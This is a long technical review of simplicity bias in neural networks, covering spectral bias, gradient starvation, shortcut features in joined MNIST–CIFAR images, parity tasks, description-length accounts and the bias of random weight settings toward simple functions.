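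Researchers call this tendency to learn low frequencies first "spectral bias". In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 neurons on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten waves of 5 to 50 cycles each. They tracked what fraction of each wave the network had learned and found that it learned the lower-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest.

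"On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks" suggests that networks learn slow waves before fast ones because fast waves are steeper. Over an interval of length 1, a wave of height 1 has a maximum slope of about 31 if it completes 5 cycles and about 314 if it completes 50. The slope of a ReLU network cannot exceed the product of the norms of its weight matrices, and gradient descent increases those norms only gradually. In the paper's experiment, the norms grew as the network fitted faster waves. But the product is only an upper limit on the slope, so the argument makes this order plausible but doesn't prove it.

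For an image classifier, frequency means how rapidly the output changes as the input image changes, not how fine the detail in the image is. This frequency is hard to measure in every direction, so the experiments in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) measured it only along the direction in which the training images varied most. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks learned the low frequencies along that direction first. In *Frequency Principle* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues report the same order in VGG16, a deep convolutional network.

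Spectral bias can also explain why networks fit noise late. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two kinds of MNIST digit, but added noise to each target that depended on the image's overall brightness. When the noise varied slowly with brightness, the network fitted it readily and did worse on new images. When the noise varied rapidly, the network learned the true pattern first, so its error on new images reached a low point before it began to fit the noise. Arpit and colleagues saw a similar early peak in accuracy with random labels, which also contain high frequencies.

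Lower frequencies are not always better. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found that training changes that improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the learned function's frequencies overall but lower them near the examples of each class.

### Agreement with a linear classifier

Another approach is to ask how much of a network's success a simpler model could account for. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks with linear classifiers. Comparing accuracies is not enough, because two classifiers can both be right 80% of the time and make entirely different mistakes. They instead calculated

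I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

I(F; Y) is how many bits of information the network's predictions F give about the correct labels Y. I(F; Y | L) is how many bits they add when the linear classifier's predictions L are already known. The difference is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier can explain.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and the network and the linear classifier are each right 80% of the time. Each model's predictions then carry 0.28 bits of information about the label. If the two models make exactly the same mistakes, the linear classifier explains all 0.28 bits of the network's performance. If their mistakes are independent, it still explains about 0.10 bits, or 34%, because both models are usually right.

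Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks with plain SGD to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When a network was as accurate as the best linear classifier, a linear classifier explained 80% of its performance. An unrelated classifier of the same accuracy would have explained 31%. The comparison somewhat favours the linear classifier, because several did equally well on this task and the researchers chose the one that best matched the network. But they didn't have to choose among classifiers for two other image tasks, where a linear classifier also explained most of the early progress.

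After this stage, the networks learned things that no linear classifier could explain, but the linear classifier still explained about as much as before, even when training continued until the network fitted every example. Part of the final network's success on new images therefore came from something simple that it had learned early and kept. The network's predictions agreed with a linear classifier's on typical images, but the network may never have been linear, since the boundary between its classes could be much more complicated.

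### Means, covariances and higher-order statistics

Simplicity can also be a property of the data. The simplest statistics of a class of images are the mean of each pixel, followed by the covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that networks use these statistics in this order, a tendency they call distributional simplicity bias.

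The order can be derived for a single neuron that separates two classes. Its weights first point along the difference between the class means. Suppose the means differ by 1 on each of two uncorrelated inputs, but within each class the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4. The neuron at first gives both inputs equal weight. As the covariances begin to affect the weights, they approach the ratio 1 to 0.25, because the second input is noisier. Higher-order statistics then adjust the direction further.

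Only the statistics needed to describe what the neuron has learned become more complex. Its boundary is a straight line at every stage, so the function doesn't become more complex in the sense that Nakkiran and colleagues meant.

To test this in larger networks, Refinetti and colleagues made simplified copies of CIFAR-10. In the crudest copy, they replaced the images in each class with random noise that had the same means and covariances. They trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, separately on each copy and on the real images, from the same starting weights, and tested each trained network on real images. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on noise was as accurate as the one trained on real images. A network trained on images from a generative network, which also captured some higher-order statistics, matched that accuracy for about 1,000 steps, and one trained on more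 realistic images matched it for about 2,000. The order was the same in a ResNet18 that had already been trained on ImageNet, so it doesn't seem to depend on small random starting weights.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment. They trained networks on real images and tested them throughout training on altered ones, in two ways:

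- They changed images of one class, moving the pixel values as little as possible, until the images had the means and covariances of another class. A network that uses only those statistics should assign the altered images to the new class.
- They generated images that matched the means and covariances of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. A network that uses only those statistics should still classify them correctly.

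Early in training, the networks largely passed both tests. One network assigned more than 40% of the altered CIFAR-10 images to the new class after about 1,000 steps. If the changes had made no difference, we would expect well under 10%, since the network would still have chosen the original class. Accuracy peaked earlier, and at a lower level, on images that matched only the pixel means than on images that also matched the covariances.

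Later, the networks got worse at both tests, sometimes falling below chance, so their loss on the generated images was U-shaped. This is compatible with the finding that networks retain what they learn early. In a real photograph of a bird, the covariances and the higher-order statistics are both evidence of a bird. A generated image lacks the higher-order structure, so a network that has learned to use that structure would classify the image less accurately. The U shape therefore shows that the networks had started to use other features as well, but not necessarily that they had lost the earlier ones.

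### Word frequencies in language models

The simplest statistics of a text are the frequencies of its tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models process. Next are the frequencies of pairs of tokens and of longer sequences. Belrose and colleagues proved that these frequencies correspond exactly to means, covariances and higher-order statistics once each token is represented as a list of numbers.

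Belrose and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights, on artificial text. In one version, each token depended only on the one before it, with the same pair frequencies as the training text. The models' loss on this text was lowest somewhere between training steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again, unlike in the image experiments. They attribute this second fall to in-context learning, in which a model uses the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. Late in training, the models predicted tokens better towards the end of an artificial sequence than near its beginning, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

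*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed over 1,400 checkpoints from transformers and two other architectures. The models' predictions were too close to the frequencies of single words early in training, then to those of word pairs, and then to those of longer sequences. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions for individual words: the word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context. However, a model can match these statistics without computing them in any recognisable way.

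To find the mechanism, Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched each trained transformer for a small set of weights that could predict the next token from the current token alone. The sets they found were necessary and sufficient for these predictions, and important to the model's overall performance. According to *Position*, a position paper by Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), such subnetworks appear early in training. So in language models too, a simple mechanism seems to form early and remain in use.

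### Amplitude before phase

We can also write an image as a sum of waves running across it in different directions. A wave's amplitude is its strength, and its phase is the position of its crests. Edges appear where the crests of many waves line up, so phases largely determine what we see. If we combine the phases of a photograph of a bird with the amplitudes of a photograph of a snake, the result looks like a noisy picture of the bird.

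In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a two-layer network to tell small patches of cotton from patches of lace. They tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. At first the network did equally well on both, so it must have been using only amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches, because it had begun to use phases. This agrees with the earlier results, since amplitudes determine the covariances in images of this kind and phases carry only higher-order statistics. Learning amplitudes before phases is different from spectral bias, because a wave of any frequency has both an amplitude and a phase.

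Their theory suggests that phases should be very hard to learn. If every wave is equally strong on average and the classes differ only in their phases, the number of examples a single neuron needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of pixels, so doubling the pixels requires about eight times as many examples. Yet networks learn to use edges in real photographs fairly quickly.

Ricci and colleagues trace this to the fact that slow waves are much stronger than fast ones in natural images. Learning slowed considerably when they set all amplitudes to the same value. It was much faster when they gave both classes the same natural amplitudes, even though these contained no information about the class. They found the same effect with ResNet18 on ImageNet photographs. Part of their mathematical explanation is still a conjecture. How hard a pattern is to learn therefore depends on the rest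 of the data as well as on the pattern itself.

### When a preference for simple functions hurts

Some tasks have no useful simple approximation. In a parity task, the label depends on whether an odd or even number of certain bits are 1. If bits 1 and 3 are relevant, 1000 is odd and 1010 is even. Changing any relevant bit changes the label, and for random inputs, knowing all but one of them predicts the label no better than knowing none. Xu and colleagues use spectral bias to explain why networks generalise badly on parity.

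In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained MLPs and small transformers on parity tasks in which half the bits were relevant. With 16 bits, both architectures learned the rule perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings. They could have memorised the examples instead, so their bias towards a rule helped here. Networks can therefore generalise on parity if the task is small enough and they have enough examples.

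Paren trained the transformer for up to 10,000 steps on training sets of different sizes. With 18 bits, adding more data eventually made the transformer worse.

| Training examples | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |

The transformer memorised most of the examples in the smallest set without learning the rule, and it learned nothing from the largest. But when Paren allowed up to 100,000 steps for the 80,000 examples, the transformer reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. The architecture could already represent the rule, but its effective capacity depended on how long it trained.

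Paren then made some of the labels wrong. The transformers were better at ignoring the wrong labels, while the MLPs tended to memorise them. When the labels were correct but the rule involved many bits, the MLPs did better, especially with more data.

In another task, the network could use five weak features, each the parity of a few bits and matching the label 60% of the time, or one strong feature that always matched. If the weak features make independent errors, a majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time, so a network has to learn the strong feature to do much better. When the strong feature involved many bits and every training example was new, the transformers failed to learn it. They often did worse with new examples than with only 8,000 examples, whereas the MLPs did better.

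These differences may not come from the architecture alone. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the MLPs, and Paren trained them with weight decay and dropout but trained the MLPs with neither. Arpit and colleagues had found that dropout hinders memorisation, so dropout may account for some of the transformers' resistance to wrong labels.

### Simple patterns or common ones?

Biderman and colleagues object that these results may not show a preference for simplicity. Networks may just learn the most common patterns first, and common patterns may tend to be simple because of how nature works or how people collect data.

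Language fits this explanation well. The word "the" appears thousands of times before most ten-word phrases appear twice, so any learner that improves with repetition would learn word frequencies early. The explanation also fits the linear networks that learned a component of strength 4 before one of strength 1, since both components have rank one and neither is simpler by that measure. In images, low frequencies dominate the data, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that spectral bias is sensitive to this imbalance.

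But the experiment with ten waves is hard to explain this way. Every wave was present throughout the data, and the fastest had ten times the amplitude of the slowest, yet the network still learned the slow waves first. Some preference for low frequencies must therefore come from the network and its training.

Parity is a less clear case. A rule that depends on one bit and a rule that depends on eight can both hold for every example, which makes them equally common if we count the examples each rule fits. The eight-bit rule is rarer if we count how often particular bit values occur, because a given bit is 1 in half of all strings, while a given combination of eight bits occurs in only 1 in 256. "Common" therefore needs a stated measure just as much as "simple" does.

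Both explanations are probably partly right. In ordinary photographs and text, simple patterns are so often the common ones that the order in which a network learns them is weak evidence of a preference for simplicity. A better test would use data in which the complicated pattern is common and the simple one is rare.

### Complexity rises during training

Whatever its cause, this order is the opposite of what the strong version of the shrinking picture predicts. During training, the learned function gains higher frequencies, moves beyond what a linear classifier can explain, and comes to depend on higher-order statistics. The weight norms in the wave experiment also grew. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (2020) reports that the network's computation became more nonlinear during training and that its activations occupied more dimensions.

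Pinson's experiments, in which the number of distinct neurons fell during training, are compatible with this. The starting weights were so small that the output was close to zero for every image. The function therefore started out about as simple as possible and became more complex even as the neurons became more alike.

The growth picture describes these runs better, but growth doesn't always stop once the network has learned the true pattern. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained a network on points in a plane, with 10% of the points mislabeled. The network's boundary between the classes was almost straight at first, then followed the true curve, and finally bent to fit the wrong labels too.

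## Easy and hard features in the same image

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images in which an easy pattern and a hard one are equally common, to separate a preference for simple patterns from a preference for common ones. Each image joins an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always pairs a 0 with an automobile and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck, so a network can learn the task from either half of the image.

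### Scrambling one half

Shah and colleagues trained four standard convolutional networks on 50,000 of these images, and all four reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half of the image the networks used, they randomly swapped the digits between test images and left the photographs and labels in place. The digit then indicates the wrong class about half the time, so a network that uses only the digit should do no better than guessing. They also ran the reverse test, swapping the photographs and leaving the digits in place.

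AUC is 1 if the network ranks every image of one class above every image of the other, and about 0.5 if its ranking is random. With scrambled digits the AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.54, while with scrambled photographs it stayed at 1.00. This held for all four networks and for three different choices of digits and objects. Scrambling the photographs also barely changed the networks' confidence.

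*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the test and reported 48% accuracy with scrambled digits and 99.9% with scrambled photographs. Adding a regulariser that favours simple functions barely changed either figure.

GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to sort the automobiles and trucks without any digits. Its effective capacity was therefore sufficient to learn the photographs, but it didn't learn to use them when the easier digits were available.

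### What makes a feature easy

Digits seem easier than photographs, but it is difficult to say by how much. Shah and colleagues therefore also made artificial data from lists of 50 numbers, where they could measure a feature's simplicity exactly by counting the linear pieces needed in the boundary between classes. The simplest feature needs one cut, because positive numbers belong to one class and negative numbers to the other. A "5-slab" feature needs four cuts, because the two classes alternate in five bands along the number line.

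Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one single-cut feature and 49 slab features. The networks used only the single-cut feature, and randomising all 49 slab features had no effect. When the single-cut feature was removed, networks learned the slab features from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy.

They also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, using a 3-slab feature in which one class sits at 0 and the other is split evenly between −1 and 1. Early in training, every example pushes the weights on the single-cut feature in the same direction, but for the slab feature, the pushes from examples at −1 and 1 largely cancel. After a fixed number of steps, the weights on the single-cut feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab feature, which have barely moved from their starting values. Here d is the number of inputs.

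So in this theorem, training doesn't remove the hard feature. The network never learns it in the first place.

Using only one feature also makes the network fragile. A classifier that combined all 50 features would have a much larger margin, and an attacker would have to alter many inputs to change its answer. Linear classifiers trained by gradient descent approach the largest margin, but these networks did not. On the combined images, Shah and colleagues found one small perturbation that fooled a network on many images, and 99.3% of the perturbation fell on the digit's pixels.

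### A worse feature can still win

When both features predict the label perfectly, using the easy one doesn't reduce accuracy on similar test data. Shah and colleagues next made the easy feature uninformative for 10% of the examples, so it could predict the label correctly at most 95% of the time. Each of the 49 slab features, which had seven bands in this experiment, still predicted the label perfectly.

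The networks still used only the easy feature, and their test accuracy was about 95%. Trying 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

The networks' training accuracy was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. The easy feature can't account for that, so the networks must have memorised many of the examples on which it failed, and simplicity bias did not prevent this memorisation in this case. They had enough capacity to store hundreds of exceptions, so limited capacity can't explain why they didn't learn a rule that would have made storing them unnecessary.

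Shah and colleagues tried several other remedies:

- **Larger networks.** A network with 2,000 hidden neurons still used only the easy feature, even with 249 hard features beside it.
- **Other training settings.** Dropout, weight decay, different optimisers and starting weights between a tenth and ten times the usual size made no difference on the artificial data.
- **Ensembles**, which combine the predictions of several separately trained networks. These helped when all the features were equally hard, because different networks learned different ones. When there was an easy but unreliable feature, every network learned it and made the same mistakes. Ten networks together were then no better than one, at 75% accuracy in a version with more noise.
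- **Adversarial training.** This made fully connected networks somewhat more robust by getting them to combine several simple features, but they still did not use the complex ones.

These results are strong evidence that the preference can be extreme, but weaker evidence about how often it is in practice, since few real tasks have a feature as clean as a 0 or a 1 on a black background.

### Gradient starvation

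The hard feature stays unlearned partly because learning the easy one removes the error that training needs to learn the hard one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Starvation* that once a network classifies an example correctly from one feature, that example contributes little gradient for learning any other.

The logistic loss shows how large the effect is. For an example with margin m, the slope of this loss has size

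1/(1 + e^m)

The slope is 0.5 at a margin of 0, where the network gives both classes equal probability, and 0.0067 at a margin of 5, about 75 times smaller. The slope multiplies every part of the gradient from this example, so the hard feature receives about 75 times less gradient even though the network has learned nothing about it.

We can follow this in a small model. Suppose each feature passes through its own chain of two weights, the easy feature is twice as large in the input as the hard one, and both start with a contribution of 0.001 to the margin. Call the contributions u and v. With very small steps they change at the rates

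du/dt = 2u/(1 + e^(u+v))

dv/dt = v/(1 + e^(u+v))

If the easy feature is missing, v reaches 5 after about 55 units of time. If both features are present, u is about 6 after the same time and v is only about 0.08. The margin is then large, so u and v change slowly, and v doesn't reach 0.1 until about t = 1,400.

In this model, the hard feature is undeveloped but not destroyed, and nothing prevents it from growing again. If the easy feature stopped predicting the label, the loss would rise and v would receive a large gradient.

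Pezeshki and colleagues give an example with two input features and a ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons. In one arrangement of the training points, no straight line separates the classes, and the network's boundary depends on both features. When the points are shifted slightly so that the horizontal feature alone separates the classes, the network ignores the vertical one. The architecture is the same, so the difference comes from whether any error remains after the network has learned the first feature.

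*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had already coined the name for a case in which every example of a class contains one feature and only some contain a second. The more frequent feature starves the less frequent one, so the network classifies examples that contain only the second with little confidence. Starvation therefore affects whichever feature the network learns later, whether rare or complicated. Why the network learns one feature faster needs a separate explanation, such as the cancelling pushes in Shah's theorem or the difference in input size in the model above.

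### Absent or only unused?

Scrambling tests whether a network uses a feature. Even if scrambling the photograph doesn't change the network's predictions, the photograph's class could still be decodable from its activations, with the final layer giving that information no weight.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, studied this with artificial images whose colour, shape and texture they could control. Some features are already partly decodable from an untrained network, because random weights preserve much of the input. Training made features useful for the task easier to decode and partly suppressed the others. When two features predicted the label equally well, networks relied more on the one that was easier to decode before training. According to Shah and colleagues' summary of the work, standard training can also reduce reliance on features that are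 correlated with each other.

This gives the shrinking picture some support, since "partly suppressed" means that some information becomes harder to recover. But the information declines in the activations, and a network can still be able to relearn information that its activations have lost.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) makes the stronger claim that a network in effect "forgets" the other features when it can fit every training example from simple ones alone. In the proposed mechanism, training amplifies the simple features disproportionately, but nothing directly forces the network to erase the others. Experiments on images that join digits with photographs gave some evidence for the effect.

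Shah and colleagues tested more directly whether training can make a network stop using a feature. They trained a network on slab features alone, so that it relied entirely on them. They then mixed its weights with random ones in different proportions and continued training on data that also contained an easy feature.

When at least half of the mixture was random, the network ended up using only the easy feature. With less randomness, it still depended much less on the slabs than before. Even the unmixed network, which already had a good solution, began to use the easy feature as well. Training reduced the network's use of something it had already learned, which the theorem about early training does not show.

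Retraining only a network's last layer can show whether an unused feature is still available. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied networks that relied on cues such as the background of a photograph. They kept the earlier layers fixed and retrained the last layer on data in which the background no longer predicted the label. This worked about as well as training methods designed to reduce reliance on such cues, so the earlier layers must often have contained the features of the object itself.

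That seems to conflict with Shah's results, but the training data differ. In a typical set of bird photographs, most water birds appear in front of water and a few appear on land. Those few keep producing a large gradient after the network has learned the background, and the network can reduce their loss by learning about the birds. In the joined images, the digit always predicts the label, so almost no gradient remains once the network has learned the digit. We might therefore expect the hard feature to be available but unused in the bird photographs, and much less developed in the joined images.

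### Blocking the easy feature

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, got networks to use the photographs without removing the digits from the images. The method trains a series of networks on the same data:

1. Train a four-layer MLP in the usual way.
2. Split each of its weight matrices into components, as with the linear maps earlier, and record the input directions of the three strongest.
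3. Start again from fresh weights, but prevent the new network from using the recorded directions.
4. Add the new network's strongest directions to the list, and repeat.

To enforce step 3, Yunis removes the blocked part of the gradient at every update. If V is a matrix whose columns are the blocked directions, the gradient ∇W becomes

∇W(I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. For example, if the blocked direction is (1, 0), a gradient of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). Yunis applies the same operation to the weights themselves.

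Yunis swaps every digit for one from the opposite class. This is a harsher test than scrambling, because a network that uses only digits should get every answer wrong.

In the early rounds, swapping the digits produced an error of nearly 100%, and swapping the photographs changed almost nothing. In later rounds, swapping the digits produced errors below 50% and swapping the photographs produced errors above 70%, so the networks were now using the photographs more than the digits. They still fitted the training data almost perfectly, but did worse on new images than the first network had.

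Pictures of the first layer's strongest directions help explain the change. In the first round, the top two directions detected digits. In later rounds, the networks learned finer and finer curves in the digits, and they started using the photographs only when little else was left to learn from the digit half.

This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' result, which the first round reproduced using ordinary training. Yunis also shows that a network will learn the hard half if the easy half becomes inaccessible, and that the method works without anyone specifying which half is easy. Muon, the optimiser that learned strong and weak components together in linear networks, still did not learn the photographs.

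Yunis also tested whether the photograph's class could be decoded from the networks' activations. Given the combined middle-layer activations of five networks, a linear classifier distinguished automobiles from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for networks from late ones. So some information about the photographs was present even in networks that did not use it.

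The uncertainty on the second figure is 3.9 points, nearly as large as the difference between the two figures, and Yunis warns that both are probably too high because the classifier was large. Random layers also preserve some information about the photograph, so without a comparison to untrained networks, we can't tell from the 65.1% figure whether training increased or reduced that information.

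The method was also much less useful on a larger task. Yunis trained ResNet18 networks on small ImageNet images, then fitted a linear classifier to their activations to classify CIFAR-100 images. An ensemble trained with blocked directions reached 30.4%, about the same as the 29.8% reached by an ensemble whose networks differed only in their random starting weights. The blocked networks seem to have found the same features in different directions. Penalising networks for similar activations worked better, reaching 35.7%, but the penalty did not improve language models.

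In the same experiment, a single network four times as wide reached only 25.1%, although it had more weights than the ten networks in the ensemble combined. The extra capacity did not lead it to learn a wider range of transferable features.

### When a hard feature repays its cost

Starvation explains how an easy feature can hold back a hard one, but not how much better the hard feature must be before a network adopts it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes an answer based on description length.

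Imagine having to send someone the labels of N images that they already have. You could first send a rule for predicting the labels and then send corrections wherever the rule is wrong or unsure. The total cost in bits is

cost of the rule + N × average cost of correcting one label

According to Marty and colleagues, a network behaves roughly as if it chose the rule that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the rule and to encode the labels using it. A complicated rule takes more bits to describe, but if it predicts well, each label takes fewer bits to encode. A hard feature becomes worth using once there are enough examples that the bits it saves on labels exceed the extra bits needed to describe it.

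Suppose the images show coloured digits, and colour predicts the label 75% of the time while digit shape always predicts it. Suppose also that describing the colour rule takes 100 bits and describing the shape rule takes 2,000. Correcting the colour rule's errors takes another 0.81 bits per label on average. The labels can also be listed without any rule, which takes 1 bit each.

| Number of examples | List the labels | Colour rule | Shape rule |
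|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | **200** | 262 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | **911** | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,156 | **2,000** |

Listing, which corresponds to memorisation, takes the fewest bits for fewer than about 530 examples. Colour takes the fewest from there to about 2,340 examples, and shape takes the fewest beyond that. If colour were right only 65% of the time, each correction would take 0.93 bits and shape would overtake colour at about 2,030 examples.

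More data can also lead a network away from the feature we want. Suppose 15% of the labels do not match the digit's shape, so correcting the shape rule's errors takes 0.61 bits per label. Each image also contains a watermark that shows how colour relates to the label in that image. A network that memorises the watermarks can combine them with colour to predict every training label, but this rule fails on images with unfamiliar watermarks. If the watermark rule takes 10,000 bits to describe, it needs fewer total bits than the shape rule and its corrections once there are more than about 13,100 examples. With fewer examples, simplicity bias favours the shape rule.

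Marty and colleagues built a benchmark with these three features, using 32 × 32 images of handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was at least 5. They could vary how well each feature predicted the label and how many watermarks there were to memorise.

To estimate how complex a rule is, they trained networks on more and more examples in which only one feature was informative. They then added up how much worse the networks' predictions were at each earlier stage than at the end. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

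They used these separate learning curves to predict how many examples it would take for a network trained on all the features together to change its preference. The predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.976. In the first scenario, networks moved from relying on colour to relying on shape as the training set grew. In the second, reliance on shape peaked at an intermediate training set size, and then networks came to rely on the watermarks instead. The networks changed their preferences gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

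The agreement is impressive, but the measure of simplicity comes from the same kind of network whose behaviour it predicts. The theory predicts how features will compete once we know how fast a network learns each one alone, but it doesn't explain why shape takes longer to learn than colour. The experiments also used only small MLPs, and the theory assumes that each rule uses its own separate set of features.

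The account fits Shah's joined images well. The digit already predicts every label, so the photograph adds no useful information, and more data of the same kind should never make it worth learning.

The case with the unreliable easy feature is less clear. In about 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples, that feature had no useful information, and listing those examples' labels would take about 4,000 bits. A slab rule should therefore give a shorter total description only if the rule itself takes less than about 4,000 bits more to describe than the easy one. Shah and colleagues didn't measure this difference, but the networks' memorisation would make sense if it was larger than that.

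### Shortcuts in images of texture

These experiments all use features that researchers deliberately combined. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in real images that people classify by texture, such as images of fabrics, types of ground, and tissue under a microscope.

They split each image into frequency components, from slow changes in brightness across the whole image to fine detail. (Frequency here describes the image, whereas in spectral bias it describes the learned function.) Then they removed one component at a time from the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. For a ResNet-50 trained on the ground images, removing the lowest component alone reduced accuracy by 28%. The lowest components mostly carry background effects such as shading or the camera's influence, while the finer ones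 contain the texture.

Next they removed the lowest components from both the training and the test images and trained new networks. This adds no information, yet accuracy rose by up to 10%. On the tissue images, ResNet-50 improved from 84% to 88%. The original networks had evidently not made full use of the fine detail. This agrees with Shah's finding that an easy feature can reduce accuracy even on data like the training set. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, the gain was only 0.6%.

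The difference was larger when the test images changed. Artificial fog, which mainly alters the low frequencies, lowered the accuracy of the original networks by as much as 70%. Removing the low frequencies recovered up to 40%. Blur, which mainly removes fine detail, had little effect on the original networks but could hurt the new ones, because they depended on that detail.

Starvation is a plausible explanation for the improvement, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Şirin and colleagues rescaled the pixel values separately for each version of the training set. Low frequencies make up most of an image's variation, so removing them and rescaling increases the amplitude of the fine detail. This increase alone may produce part of the improvement, since networks learn higher-amplitude features faster. Keeping the low frequencies but raising the fine detail to the same amplitude would help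 separate the two effects.

Low frequencies were not always a harmful shortcut. For galaxy images and satellite photographs, removing them lowered accuracy on uncorrupted images by about 1% but raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3% to 7%.

Pretraining on large image collections helped in some cases. On the ground images, the pretrained model DINOv2 gained up to 1.5% from removing the low frequencies. The much larger DINOv3 gained nothing, so it seems to have used the fine detail already. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, got much worse without the low frequencies. Şirin and colleagues suggest that training on captions makes a model more likely to learn broad descriptions of objects. On the tissue images, a specialised model with 300 million weights reached 90%, only two points more than the 25-million-weight ResNet-50 trained without the lowest frequencies.

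## Picking fitting networks at random

Gradient descent or a close variant trained nearly every network described so far, so the preference for simple functions could come from the optimiser, the architecture or both. One way to find out is to set a network's weights at random, discard the network if it gets any training example wrong, and repeat until one fits. If networks found this way also do well on new examples, gradient descent is not the main source of simplicity. Shrinking can't be the source either, because these networks have had no training that could have removed anything.

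### Some functions have more weight settings than others

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) use the term "parameter-function map" for the mapping from each setting to the function it computes. A function's probability is the chance that randomly drawn weights produce it, which depends on the distribution we draw them from, for example uniform between −1 and 1.

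For example, a classifier might take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. In a quarter of all weight settings, both weights are positive and the classifier computes "x₁ or x₂". In another quarter, both are negative and it always outputs no. Four other functions, such as "x₁ and not x₂", are each computed by an eighth of the settings. No setting computes the remaining ten of the 16 possible functions.

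Suppose we learn that the right answer for (1, 0) is yes. Half of the settings fit this answer, and three-quarters of those also output yes for (1, 1). If each of the 16 functions had an equal share of the settings, only half would. So a random choice among fitting weights can favour one answer on an unseen input, without any training.

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven such inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, and a yes-or-no output. Seven inputs can form 128 different strings, so a function is a list of 128 yes-or-no answers, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, such lists. The network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. If all the functions were equally likely, the chance of any function appearing twice in ten billion draws would be about 1 in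 7 × 10¹⁸.

In fact, some functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked them by frequency, the function at rank r had a probability of about

1/(88.7r)

The most common function therefore appears in about 1.1% of draws and the hundredth most common in about 0.011%. If the formula holds down to the rarest function, which no experiment could check, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Drawing the weights from different distributions barely changed the curve.

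The frequent functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure that is low when a list repeats the same pieces. Frequency also correlated with the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, and with how rarely a change in the input changed the output.

Information theory gives a reason to expect that the functions random networks produce often are simple. We can identify a function with a probability of 1/1,024 using a code of about 10 bits, provided we also describe the architecture and the way of drawing weights. That extra description is short and the same for every function, so a frequent function must have a short description. But a function with a short description need not be frequent. For example, a parity rule over many bits has a short description, yet networks have trouble learning it. The argument also doesn't prove that any function is frequent, as Valle Pérez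 and colleagues acknowledge, so the evidence that some functions are more frequent than others comes from the experiments.

### Why uneven shares help on new data

Most random networks need not be simple under this formula. Each complicated function is very rare, but there are enormously many of them. Each doubling of the rank doubles the number of functions and roughly halves the probability of each, so it adds the same 1/128 of the total probability. Half of the probability therefore belongs to functions beyond rank 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

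Training data make the true function more likely relative to the others. Suppose it is at rank 1,000, with a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and every other function matches each training label half of the time. After 10 examples, about one in 1,024 of the wrong networks still fits, so the true function makes up only 1% of the networks that fit. It makes up 92% after 20 examples and 99.99% after 30. If all functions were equally likely to begin with, about 270 million would still fit after 100 examples, and picking one at random would predict the other 28 strings no better than chance.

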